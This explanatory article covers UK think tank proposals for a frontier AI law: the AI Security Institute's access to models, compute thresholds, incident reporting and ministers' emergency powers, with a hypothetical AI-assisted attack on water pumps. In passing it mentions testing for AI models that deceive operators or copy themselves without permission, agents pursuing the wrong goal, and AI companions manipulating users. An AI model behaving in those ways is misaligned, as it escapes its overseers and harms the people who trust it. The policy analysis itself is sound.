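# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposals for a UK frontier AI bill

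## The promised law, the AI Security Institute and the think tank

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that works on extreme risks, including those from AI. In 2024 and 2025 it published proposals on how the UK should govern the companies that build the most powerful AI models. They covered the contents of a new law, the legal powers of the government's own testing body, and what ministers should be able to do in an emergency. CLTR had a particular law in mind, because Labour had won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that pledged binding rules for those companies. The expected law soon became known as "the AI bill", or the frontier AI bill, but Parliament had still not passed one by December 2026.

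### Frontier AI and the gap in British law

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models that qualify change constantly, and one at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it three years later, but the companies change much less. The models' generality matters as much as their capability, because the same model can draft a letter, write software or answer a question about chemistry, and its developer does not choose which of these a customer will ask for.

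British regulation focused on how AI was used and paid little attention to who had built it. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, trace the history of this approach in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. They themselves favour a regulator for frontier developers. In 2017 the Royal Society, the national academy of science, argued that particular uses of machine learning might merit restriction but overarching rules would be inappropriate. A House of Lords committee took a similar view the next year, and thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Boris Johnson's government, which wanted leaving the European Union to bring economic benefits, rebranded this light-touch approach as "pro-innovation". Its 2021 strategy left AI to the existing regulators, each applying existing law in its own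 field, though ministers admitted that the regulators might contradict one another or overlap. In July 2022 the government asked them to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones.

This is sensible. A financial regulator can recognise an unfair lending decision, and it matters little whether a clerk or a model made it. But some harms belong to no sector. If a model gives someone real help in making a chemical weapon, the criminal law can deal with that person, but the danger began when a company trained and released the model, and no sector regulator had the job of examining that step.

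ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the omission harder to ignore. Rishi Sunak's government responded in 2023 with a testing institute and an international summit, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Unlike the EU, it made no rules for the development of frontier models.

### What Labour promised

Labour's earliest version of the promise was its most detailed. At the summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, companies including Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to cooperate with governments on testing advanced models before and after release. According to the Morning Star, Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow science secretary, said his party would instead require companies to report their intent to train models beyond certain capabilities, carry out safety tests under independent oversight and keep their information secure.

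In February 2024, Kyle said Labour would move "from a voluntary code to a statutory code", as reported in Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. Companies would have to give the government their test data, a requirement that Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* described as going significantly further than the Bletchley agreement.

Kyle gave the best-known version of the pledge at the London Tech Week conference on 12 June 2024, three weeks before the election. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) quotes him as saying Labour would "require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data". He wanted to maintain the standards of the voluntary code without disrupting it, and to have a law already in place for any new company entering the market. By his account, the law would mostly make compulsory what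 the leading companies had already accepted. He left it unclear who would receive the data. In February he had spoken of companies telling "us", meaning the government, but "release" could equally mean publication.

Reports of the speech differ on whether Labour would legislate to secure an institution or to bind companies. In Davies's account, Kyle said he would keep the AI Safety Institute, the new testing body, and "put it on a statutory footing". Krupa (2024), in *UK Labour government would legislate for AI rules, lawmaker says*, understood him to mean that Labour would keep the institute and put the rules into legislation. In *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, the law firm Osborne Clarke also took the party's position to be that the companies' voluntary commitments would gain a statutory footing.

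The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, *Change*, gives half a sentence to regulating AI companies, in a passage on innovation that also covers data centres and research budgets. It promises "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the rest of the sentence promises a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The passage does not mention tests, safety data or the institute.

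Labour won, and on 17 July 2024 the new government set out its programme in the King's Speech, which the government writes and the monarch reads to open a session of Parliament. On AI, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for imposing duties on the developers of the most powerful models. In the printed text, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), a bill's name usually follows the commitment it is meant to carry out, but none follows this one, and the contents list has no AI bill. The list does include a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, through which ministers would seek some powers over AI companies in 2026. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the government had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws". DAC Beachcroft's *The Kings Speech some surprising implications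 for Data Privacy and Cyber* found two mentions of artificial intelligence in 104 pages of briefing notes, neither of them pointing to a bill.

Nine days later Kyle, by now the cabinet minister for science and technology, gave Parliament the fullest official account of the plan. It came near the end of *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Kyle, 2024), a written statement mainly about economic growth. The law would apply to the few developers of the most powerful models and would create no new rules for people who use AI. It would focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today" and put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. A consultation would follow "shortly".

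A British law of this kind normally begins with a consultation, in which the department publishes its plans, collects responses and replies to them. Ministers then introduce a bill in the Commons or the Lords, and each House debates it in principle, examines it clause by clause and votes on changes. Once both Houses agree on a text, the monarch gives assent and the bill becomes an Act, though many of its duties may take effect only when ministers make further regulations. The frontier AI bill was delayed at the first step. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025), published fourteen months after the election, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney complained that the department had not even held the consultation.

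### The AI Security Institute

The institute that Kyle proposed to put into law was then less than a year old. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government had set up earlier in 2023, and took its new form that November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding document, gave it three jobs: to test advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. Testing means finding out which of a model's abilities might be dangerous, such as helping with a cyber attack or a biological weapon, and how easily a user can get past its safeguards. The institute would also look for signs that a model could deceive its operators or copy itself without permission.

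Ministers gave two reasons for having the state do this. First, most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Second, some tests need secret knowledge. An examiner has to know the right answer to judge a model's advice on weapons, and on national security matters only governments know it.

The same document limited the institute's role. The institute "is not a regulator", and it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Information would pass to it "on a voluntary basis", and access to the models also came by agreement. Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* that Sunak had announced in June 2023 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access. The Bletchley agreement brought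 in more companies.

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, says the arrangement has worked rather well. It tests leading systems before their public release, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and describes "privileged access" to the way companies develop their models. But all of this access depends on the companies' consent. The institute's founding remit gives it no power to make a developer hand over a model before release, answer questions about how it was trained, or report that something has gone wrong. Nor can the institute hold back a release if the test results are alarming. It can test open-weight models without permission once they are released, because anyone can download their trained parameters, but by then the developer cannot recall them.

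In February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In *AI Security Institute*, his written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He added that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

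The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the founding document. In 2023 the UK government had named societal impacts as one of four priorities for early testing, with biased outputs and effects on democracy among the examples. The new name therefore marked some narrowing. The institute was still concerned about AI systems acting against human wishes, since Kyle also warned of risks "from the models themselves". Its legal position did not change. Kyle said its work rested on partnerships with companies, and did not mention the statutory footing he had promised seven months before.

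### Two meanings of "statutory footing"

Kyle promised less than it may seem. Parliament can do two separate things for a body like AISI. It can pass an Act that establishes the body in law and states its purpose. Or it can give the body a power to compel, such as the right to demand a document or a model from a company, with a penalty for refusal.

Putting a body on a statutory footing does not in itself give it regulatory powers, and a government can grant new powers without putting a new body into law. The 2024 King's Speech included an example of each. In its notes on the speech, the Prime Minister's Office promised to put the National Wealth Fund, a state investor, on "a permanent statutory footing", which does not make the fund a regulator. The government also promised a bill to strengthen the powers of the water regulator, which already existed. Powers need not go to the body that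 does the technical work. An Act could let the Secretary of State demand test results from AI companies and leave AISI, still an ordinary part of the department, to analyse them.

Putting AISI in statute would give it permanence, in that Parliament rather than ministers would decide whether to close it or change its purpose. Ministers created the institute by their own decision and can now do either the same way, just as Kyle changed its name. An Act that did only this would not give AISI access to any model a company chose to withhold. In the July 2024 statement, Kyle promised the institute "a permanent remit" but named no powers. He also promised requirements on developers, but did not say who would enforce them. In her PoliticsHome article, Olney asked for both a statutory footing for the institute and the regulatory powers to go with it, and treated them as distinct.

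### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

CLTR was founded in 2020 because, it says, policymakers tend to neglect important problems in favour of urgent ones. Its stated mission is "to transform global resilience to extreme risks", by which it means high-impact threats with global reach, such as engineered pandemics and major accidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. From its office in Whitehall, it offers officials expertise and what it calls "extra hands".

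CLTR describes itself as independent and non-partisan, but much of its money comes from philanthropy with an interest in the subject. In August 2024, the American funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million more from other donors (*The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, 2024). It counted the grant towards its work on advanced AI and on pandemics. CLTR also says it is inspired by some of the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long treated AI as a grave danger. None of this makes the proposals wrong, and the grant was for general support rather than for any particular paper. But CLTR and its largest known backer already agreed that advanced AI might be extremely dangerous, and a reader who doubts that will want to see how much of each proposal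 depends on that view.

Jess Whittlestone, one of the two people who matter most for the AI proposals, led CLTR's AI policy work. She had previously held research posts at Cambridge and has a doctorate in behavioural science. She co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on managing the risks of what it terms "'frontier AI' models", which GovAI's page *Jess Whittlestone* lists among her publications. In a 2023 profile in TIME, she said governments needed to move towards real accountability and stop "relying on pinky promises from companies", but she also worried that extreme risks were crowding out attention to inequality and the concentration of power.

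Tommy Shaffer Shane came to CLTR from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry that houses AISI and would write the bill. According to *Tommy Shaffer Shane*, a profile by the American security think tank CNAS, he led a £10 million programme at the department on detecting disinformation and assessed some of the risks of frontier AI. His doctoral research at King's College London is on AI incidents, the subject of his 2024 CLTR paper.

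CLTR has no official role, and its standing with government depends on people like these and on its usefulness. TIME reported that Whittlestone spent much of her time advising British officials on the technical side of AI policy. In August 2023, before the Bletchley summit, CLTR published a briefing paper with a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), including Whittlestone, wrote it to inform the government's approach to AI risk.

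A government measure's resemblance to an earlier CLTR proposal does not by itself show that CLTR caused it. Officials, advisers and researchers read the same papers and attended the same meetings, and some had done one another's jobs. Kyle announced his first requirements for frontier companies in November 2023, a few months after the briefing paper but before CLTR published its proposals for a bill.

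## What the bill should cover and what powers the institute should have

In early 2024, CLTR set out what it wanted from a frontier AI law. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had just replied to a consultation on AI regulation, accepting that the most capable general-purpose systems would need binding rules but not committing to a date. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson welcomed this but thought ministers were moving too slowly. Several of their eight recommendations aimed to speed up the process. They asked the government to publish a roadmap with deadlines, make clear who in government is responsible for what, and work out which open questions need only a "good enough" answer before drafting starts. The other recommendations dealt with what the law should contain.

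### What CLTR recommended

The law would cover "frontier" AI companies and highly capable general-purpose systems. Existing regulators would keep regulating most specific uses of AI, but CLTR thought they would struggle to hold the developers of general-purpose models to account, and that the burden might fall on smaller firms instead.

CLTR did not say how capable a model must be for the bill to cover it. It called this one of the key issues to resolve before legislating, and asked for a process to update the threshold as the technology changed. It also left open whether the law should cover "narrow" models in dangerous fields. For example, a model that only designs proteins might still help someone make a pathogen.

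CLTR was more definite about companies' duties. Companies would have to report training runs above some threshold, regularly update the government on how they assess risk, and give outsiders more information about their models and more access to them. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, so if companies had to report early enough, officials would learn of a powerful system before anyone could use it. CLTR also wanted the government to form its own view of good safety practice, including how companies govern themselves, because it thought ministers had too often asked the companies for the answers. The government would also commit to making good practice a legal requirement.

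Whittlestone and colleagues wanted the institute to have one power, a legal right of access to models. They wrote of putting "AISI's access to AI models on a statutory footing", which is more specific than Peter Kyle's promise that July to put the institute itself on one. CLTR did not ask for AISI to license models, fine companies or block releases, and it did not say who should enforce the new duties.

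CLTR also did not want access and reporting to wait for a complete bill. The United States had used an existing defence law to make companies report, and CLTR asked whether British ministers could do something similar through existing powers or secondary legislation (regulations that ministers make under an Act already in force). It did not name a suitable Act. The American example showed a risk of this approach, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind those reports in January 2025.

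CLTR acknowledged that its proposed rules for frontier models, especially those about releasing them, might keep out new competitors and entrench the companies they were meant to restrain. It offered no solution, and asked the government to work through the trade-off with the Competition and Markets Authority.

Officials had heard these ideas. CLTR had been advising the government on AI regulation since late 2022, including on how to define the scope of a law and what to do about open-source releases. For some months before the recommendations appeared, Whittlestone had spent a day a week on secondment to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), working with its AI regulation teams. This is good evidence of access to the Conservative government's officials, but much weaker evidence of access to Labour, which was then in opposition and already calling for a statutory code.

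### The 2023 papers behind the plan

Whittlestone had worked through much of the reasoning the year before, with two sets of co-authors. *Frontier AI Regulation* begins with three reasons these models are hard to govern: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and the abilities soon spread beyond the company that first produced them. Whittlestone and her co-authors concluded that governments needed a way to set safety standards, registration and reporting to show them how models were being developed, and some way to make developers comply, possibly including licences.

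*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a briefing paper CLTR wrote with the Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, had a much broader scope. It covered an AI system's design and training, its first use, and its slow spread across society. It recommended intervening as close as possible to the point where a risk arises, which for a general-purpose model is often before anyone uses it.

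The Centre for Long-Term Resilience set policymakers three goals: to see how companies develop models, to promote good practice, and to create incentives and enforce rules. The goals build on one another, since a government without this information has little authority to tell companies how to improve. Under the first goal, the Centre proposed that developers share a model's intended functions, the computing power used in training, its test results and details of its training data. Officials could consult this information in a central register. The Centre was tentative on enforcement, recommending only that the government "explore" licensing, registration and liability.

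The reporting duties of 2024 clearly come from this, though CLTR's list was much shorter by then. The briefing paper also covered job losses, watermarks for AI-generated content and a ban on autonomous agents in functions such as the nuclear deterrent. Little of that belongs in a law about a handful of developers. By 2024 CLTR was asking for legal requirements on the points where it thought experts already agreed.

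### Choosing a threshold

CLTR left open the threshold that would determine who must comply. Legislators have mostly based such thresholds on the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic calculations. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with academics at Oxford and elsewhere, compares the options at the time. The EU's AI Act used 10²⁵ operations and the American executive order 10²⁶. A Californian bill, SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed soon afterwards, used a training cost of $100 million.

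Thresholds set in computing operations or in money go out of date. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number of operations covers more and more companies, including some well behind the frontier. A fixed sum of money can become too high a threshold, because the same $100 million buys a more capable model every year and a dangerous one may eventually cost less. Both kinds of threshold can miss a small model built for a harmful purpose.

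The government mainly cares about capability. Janjeva and colleagues had preferred a full understanding of capabilities to proxies such as a model's size or the money spent on it, partly because future models might become more capable with fewer resources. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so early notice of a training run has to depend on some proxy. A crude proxy does limited harm if it only triggers a report, but it would be a poor basis for forbidding a release.

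The Tony Blair Institute expected that regulators would need a combination of measures, updated over time, and advised against fixing any of them in the Act. Ministers and expert bodies would set the figures later. This fits CLTR's request for an adaptable threshold, but Parliament would be voting on duties without knowing exactly who would owe them, and a later minister could raise the threshold until the law applied to no one.

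### One foreign model under two laws

Suppose a company in California trains a general-purpose model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations and wants to sell access to it in Britain. The bill would cover the company if Parliament adopted the EU's compute threshold, but not if it adopted the higher American one.

Under a narrow law like the one CLTR proposes, the company reports the training run, explains how it is assessing the risks and gives AISI access to the model for testing. The Tony Blair Institute would add monitoring and incident reporting after release, because many dangers depend on who uses a model and what they connect it to. A hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes still answers to the health regulators. A ten-person firm that turns it into a tutoring app has no duties under the new law and may have very few under any other, since the Blair Institute identifies educational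 technology as one of the areas with no regulator.

A broad law might regulate the model from its development to its use in the classroom. The Californian company would have to tell the firm in Leeds about the model's known weaknesses, perhaps including bias, and the firm would have its own duties when using the model with children. The law might also cover a laboratory whose small biology model is far below the computing threshold. It would cover more of the harms people already complain about, but hundreds of small companies would need lawyers.

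The Blair Institute favoured a narrow bill, at least at first. It thought the government lacked the resources to regulate so diffuse a technology more widely, and that a wider regime would harm small innovators. Its support was conditional on ministers publishing a timetable for dealing with everything else and funding the existing regulators properly. At the time, the government had allocated those regulators £10 million for AI, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. Without such a timetable, a narrow bill would not change the position of the firm in Leeds.

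Neither version makes the Californian company comply. The company trains its model abroad, before offering it to anyone in Britain, so a duty to report the training run has force only if the company already has British business to lose. It could respond to a fine by launching everywhere else first. If it publishes the model's weights, people in Britain can download them even if it has no British customers. The Tony Blair Institute concluded that slowing a model's release in the UK alone does little for safety, and that Britain should be realistic about its bargaining power.

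Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, began from the same facts and drew a more ambitious conclusion. They argued that the bill must have an international scope because the companies are scattered around the world and their models cross borders easily. They too would put the duties on frontier companies and spare start-ups. Jakob Mökander and Robert Trager helped to write both papers, so the agreement between them is not fully independent.

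Britain could make compliance cheaper by accepting other countries' tests. The Blair Institute proposed that Britain should not repeat public-safety testing done in another country that had signed the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A Californian company would then be tested once rather than several times. But Britain would be relying on a foreign government to keep testing, which is risky given that the American executive order on AI was revoked.

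### Whether AISI should be the regulator

All these plans would give AISI a role in testing models or in the science behind the tests. They differ on whether it should also have the power to give orders.

The Tony Blair Institute firmly opposed giving AISI the power to enforce rules. It wanted an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, comparable to the National Physical Laboratory, which would develop the science of testing and promote common international standards. It argued that AISI's influence comes from companies and governments trusting its expertise, and that AISI would lose that trust if it began to enforce rules. The Blair Institute cited as a precedent the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data and is independent of the health department by law, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. It also cited the Centre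 for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it said was less effective because the government never made it independent as planned.

There is something in the point about trust. An engineer will probably explain more to a visiting scientist than to an inspector, and a company that fears a fine will send its lawyers to the meeting. But CLTR had already given the best reply. Voluntary agreements, it warned, risk "an overly deferential relationship with industry", in which the government cannot challenge companies where it most needs to. An institute that can lose its access by annoying a company has a reason not to annoy it. It matters, too, who was in the room. Contributors to the Blair Institute's paper included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, who could be expected to prefer a scientific partner to a regulator. (CLTR's Ben Robinson also contributed. The paper states that contributing did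 not mean endorsing every point, so its recommendations cannot count as CLTR's.)

The Blair Institute's own scheme also weakens the argument. AISI would publicly report whether companies were complying, and until a regulator took over, ministers could impose penalties based on its evidence. A company penalised because of AISI's findings is unlikely to be reassured that a minister, rather than AISI, imposed the penalty.

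The two think tanks were closer on model access than the argument about regulators suggests. The Blair Institute wanted a competent authority to settle the details after the Act had passed, so access could still be made compulsory. It was worried about how deep that access would go. Some tests only require sending a model questions, as a customer does, while others may require the weights or the training data, which are the company's most valuable secrets. If Britain demands those, other governments may too, and each additional copy could be stolen. A bill would have to specify how deep the right of access goes, which CLTR did not do.

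Caputo and colleagues also favoured an arm's-length scientific body. Their concern with foreign developers is another reason for that choice, since another country can accept a scientific finding more easily than a British regulator's ruling. But scientific standing would not give the body the power to make developers hand over their models.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, would make AISI the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This would be faster than setting up a new regulatory function, which the Blair Institute estimates would take several years, because AISI already employs people who know how to test these systems. But an institute that enforced its own standards would have some reason to defend them when the science changed. A weakness specific to ControlAI's design is that it calls the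 regulator independent but places it under DSIT, the department that promotes the British AI industry.

ControlAI wrongly claimed that the government had already promised the move. Ministers had promised AISI a statutory footing, and according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, they meant this to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. ControlAI's larger ambition is a different law, its own draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. A purely scientific AISI could not carry out that law alone, because a ban has to be enforced.

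The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, wants statutory powers to replace voluntary access. In August 2025 it proposed five tests for the bill, including who gets to decide what "safe AI" means. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), it wanted AI brought into line with industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, where companies cannot put a new product on the market and let the authorities examine it only by invitation. Aviation regulators, however, know fairly well what a safe aircraft is, whereas the Blair Institute could find no widely established standards for a safe frontier model. The lack of standards is a good reason to hesitate before letting anyone certify models, but not to withhold a right to inspect them, because inspection is one way to develop those standards.

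Ritchie and colleagues favour a flexible, principles-based frontier regulator. The law would state what a company must achieve and leave the company some choice about how. The Blair Institute also liked a principles-based approach, but thought a new regulator could wait because it judged the risks from the models available in 2024 to be limited.

That judgement has become outdated faster than the rest of its paper. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie concedes that Labour's case in 2024 relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities, at a time when the best systems "could just about search the web independently". Ritchie argues that by 2026 some systems were powerful enough to justify regulation in their own right, but AISI still could not compel a company to act on a danger it found. CLTR's right of access would let AISI find the danger, but somebody else would still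 need the power to act on it. CLTR took up that problem in September 2025, when it warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon.

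## Incident reporting and emergency powers

Tests before release cannot find every danger. A model may pass AISI's tests and then go wrong months later in a benefits office, and ministers may never hear of it unless someone complains to a journalist. CLTR addressed this problem in June 2024, eight days before the general election, and in September 2025 it addressed what ministers could do once they learned of an incident.

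### Incidents the government does not see

Shaffer Shane wrote in *AI incident reporting* that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in AI systems since 2014. His point was that this figure includes only failures that reached the press. DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of what was going wrong. Some regulators would collect reports in their own fields, but he did not expect these to capture the new harms that frontier models might cause.

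He listed four kinds of incident that DSIT might miss. Failures in the most capable general-purpose models, such as biased output or an agent pursuing the wrong goal, could affect everyone who relies on them. The government's own systems could wrongly stop someone's benefits, contribute to a miscarriage of justice or mismark an exam. Companies might catch people using their models for disinformation or biological weapons and not tell the government. And AI companions, tutors and therapists could manipulate or radicalise people who had come to trust them. In 2023, an AI system encouraged a Belgian man to end his life.

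Shaffer Shane compared AI with aviation and medicine, where authorities collect reports of failures and investigate them. British airlines, for example, must report serious safety occurrences to the aviation regulator, and a separate branch of government investigates accidents to find the cause rather than someone to blame. Other airlines can then learn from the accident. Shaffer Shane wanted a similar system for AI. It would show how AI was causing harm in practice, speed up the response to major incidents and give AISI early warning of larger ones.

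AI failures are harder to notice than aviation accidents. Everyone can see that an aircraft has left the runway, but a model can give slightly worse advice to some patients without any obvious sign of failure. People also need a reason to be candid. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, instead of to the aviation regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines whether a regulator should receive the reports, as well as near misses and the threshold for compulsory reporting.

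Shaffer Shane made three modest recommendations, all of which DSIT could have carried out without a new law. He wanted the government to start with incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by adding them to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the template public bodies use to describe their algorithms. He also wanted DSIT to ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps were, and to build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

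But none of the three put a reporting duty on AI companies. That left out the incidents where a duty was most needed, because a company that catches a customer asking how to make a pathogen may be the only one that knows. California, New York and the EU now require AI incident reporting, according to The Future Society's *AI security policy*, which adds that "reporting is not response". CLTR has also tried to gather some evidence without waiting for companies. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, an archived copy of the think tank's AI page, lists a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" from February 2026, intended to detect worrying autonomous behaviour by AI systems in the real world.

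### The preparedness framework

Shaffer Shane's second report, *Preparing for AI security incidents*, made 34 proposals, which CLTR hoped to see in the AI bill. CLTR published it on 30 September 2025. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon gives 25 September, but Longterm Wiki's copy of CLTR's own page gives the 30th, and TIME, which saw the report in advance, expected it that day.

The report focused on acute dangers, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. CLTR's plan had four aims, which Whittaker summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. *Anticipation* means getting information about threats from frontier AI early enough to assess the risks and plan for different scenarios. This would rely on much the same reporting and model access that CLTR had requested in 2024. *Prevention* means that government and companies manage known threats in proportion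 to the risk.

*Preparation* means regularly testing how the whole of society would respond. Officials would hold exercises with the leading AI companies. Exercises are good at exposing mundane problems, such as an out-of-date phone number or a night shift with no authority to suspend an account. *Response* means having strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly during an incident.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) wanted the bill to give ministers emergency powers to obtain information from an AI company, direct what it did and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents to the government, since ministers cannot use these powers on an incident they don't know about.

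CLTR modelled the framework on the UK's approach to biological security. The government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy has four pillars: understand, prevent, detect and respond. CLTR's framework is similar but has preparation in place of detection. AI and disease have much in common as threats. A pathogen can come from an accident or an attacker, may well emerge abroad, and can't be recalled once it has spread. But in a pandemic the state runs many of the hospitals and laboratories it needs. In an AI emergency a private company probably holds both the evidence and the means to shut the system down, so the government needs legal powers that matter less in public health.

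CLTR also asked for a published AI Security Strategy, a counterpart to the Biological Security Strategy, to make clear who was accountable for what. The UK government explains in its resilience action plan that a lead department plans for each risk in its national security risk assessment. An AI-assisted attack on the water supply could plausibly fall to the environment department, DSIT or the cyber security agency, and it would be better to decide which of them leads before such an attack happens.

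CLTR concludes from Covid that governments should prepare for unlikely disasters. The same action plan acknowledges that Britain was not as prepared for the pandemic as it should have been. Britain had a pandemic plan and held a large exercise in 2016, but the official inquiry found that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and had not acted on enough of what it learned. Regular AI exercises could fail in the same way, for example if officials rehearsed a cyber attack every year and then faced a different kind of emergency.

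### What existing emergency law can do

CLTR called the companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile" and thought existing law was too old to be much help. Shaffer Shane told TIME that the government would be relying on "20- or 50 year-old legislation" not written for this kind of technology. He said officials who needed to act within hours might pull the levers and find them "not really attached to anything". He did not name any Acts in the interview, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law, is about 20 years old and shows the difficulty.

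On paper, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers respond to an emergency with regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. The emergency must have happened, be under way or be about to happen, and it must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers must also need the regulations urgently because existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or within seven days if Parliament has not approved them.

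CLTR's claim that the government lacks the powers it needs is a little too strong, because ministers could probably make a regulation under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 ordering an AI company to hand over its records. But their lawyers would have to draft it during the emergency, for an industry that barely existed when the Act was passed. They would have no precedent to follow, since even in the Covid pandemic ministers used public health law and a new Act instead. The 2004 Act also does not help with a danger that is not yet an emergency, such as an alarming test result, when information might be most useful.

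Ministers seem to agree that the 2004 Act is not enough. In September 2026 they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. In October, the government warned in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

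The restrictions in the 2004 Act are meant to prevent abuse of emergency powers. An emergency aid worker, writing in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, supports a review of these powers but wants governments to weigh them against the risk of "authoritarian capture". A minister who can switch off a popular chatbot within hours might be tempted to do so during protests. Any new power would need a tight definition of an emergency and should expire unless Parliament renews it.

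### A constructed example: an attack on the water supply

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang abroad uses AI agents running on an American company's model to break into a British water company and stop its pumps.

If security staff at an AI company caught a gang using an account to probe the control systems of British water companies, and closed the account, no British law would require them to tell anyone. They might tell AISI, which they know well. CLTR's proposals would require them to report a serious incident, and officials could then warn every water company the same day. But this would be a near miss, because the gang had not yet damaged anything. Officials might never hear about it if the law excluded near misses, but if the law covered all of them, this report might be one of thousands about closed accounts.

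The gang opens new accounts, and on Tuesday night the water company's pumps stop. Existing law handles such an attack fairly well. The Network and Information Systems Regulations require operators of essential services to report certain cyber incidents, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cut the deadline for a first report to 24 hours, according to TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The National Cyber Security Centre, which leads on such threats, has plenty of experience with them. Its 2025 review classed 204 of 429 incidents as nationally significant, according to Parliament's science and technology office (POST, 2026). However, the water company can report only what it knows, and to its engineers this looks like any other cyber attack.

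By Wednesday, investigators suspect that the gang is using AI agents. They want the AI company's records to see what the agents did and which other companies they have targeted. At present, ministers can ask for these records. The police can also seek evidence through a criminal investigation, which can be slow when it crosses borders. Under the information power CLTR proposes, a minister could demand the records that day. Even a willing company might prefer an order, because its lawyers would worry about handing over customers' data without one.

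Suppose a gang has used an AI model to help disable the pumps at two water companies. Ministers want the AI company to block similar requests and watch for new accounts opened by the gang. They could ask the company to do this, or start drafting emergency regulations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the Secretary of State give orders where national security is at risk, but the government originally designed that power for organisations the bill regulates, such as the water companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal would let ministers direct the AI company itself.

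Suppose that this fails too, and on Friday ministers decide to restrict access to the model. They have no power designed for this, and CLTR proposes giving them one. It would be awkward to use, because blocking the model in Britain would not stop a gang abroad, and would take the model away from British hospitals and perhaps from the people repairing the pumps. To stop the gang, the company would have to suspend the model, or at least its agents, worldwide.

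An American company might refuse to obey a British minister's emergency order, and a fine imposed two years later would come too late to help. TIME suggested that CLTR's approach might appeal to other countries with little jurisdiction over AI companies. Its exercises and planning might, but a minister needs jurisdiction to give an emergency order, just as a regulator does to enforce a rule. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause the government tabled in October 2026 would claim jurisdiction over AI companies anywhere in the world.

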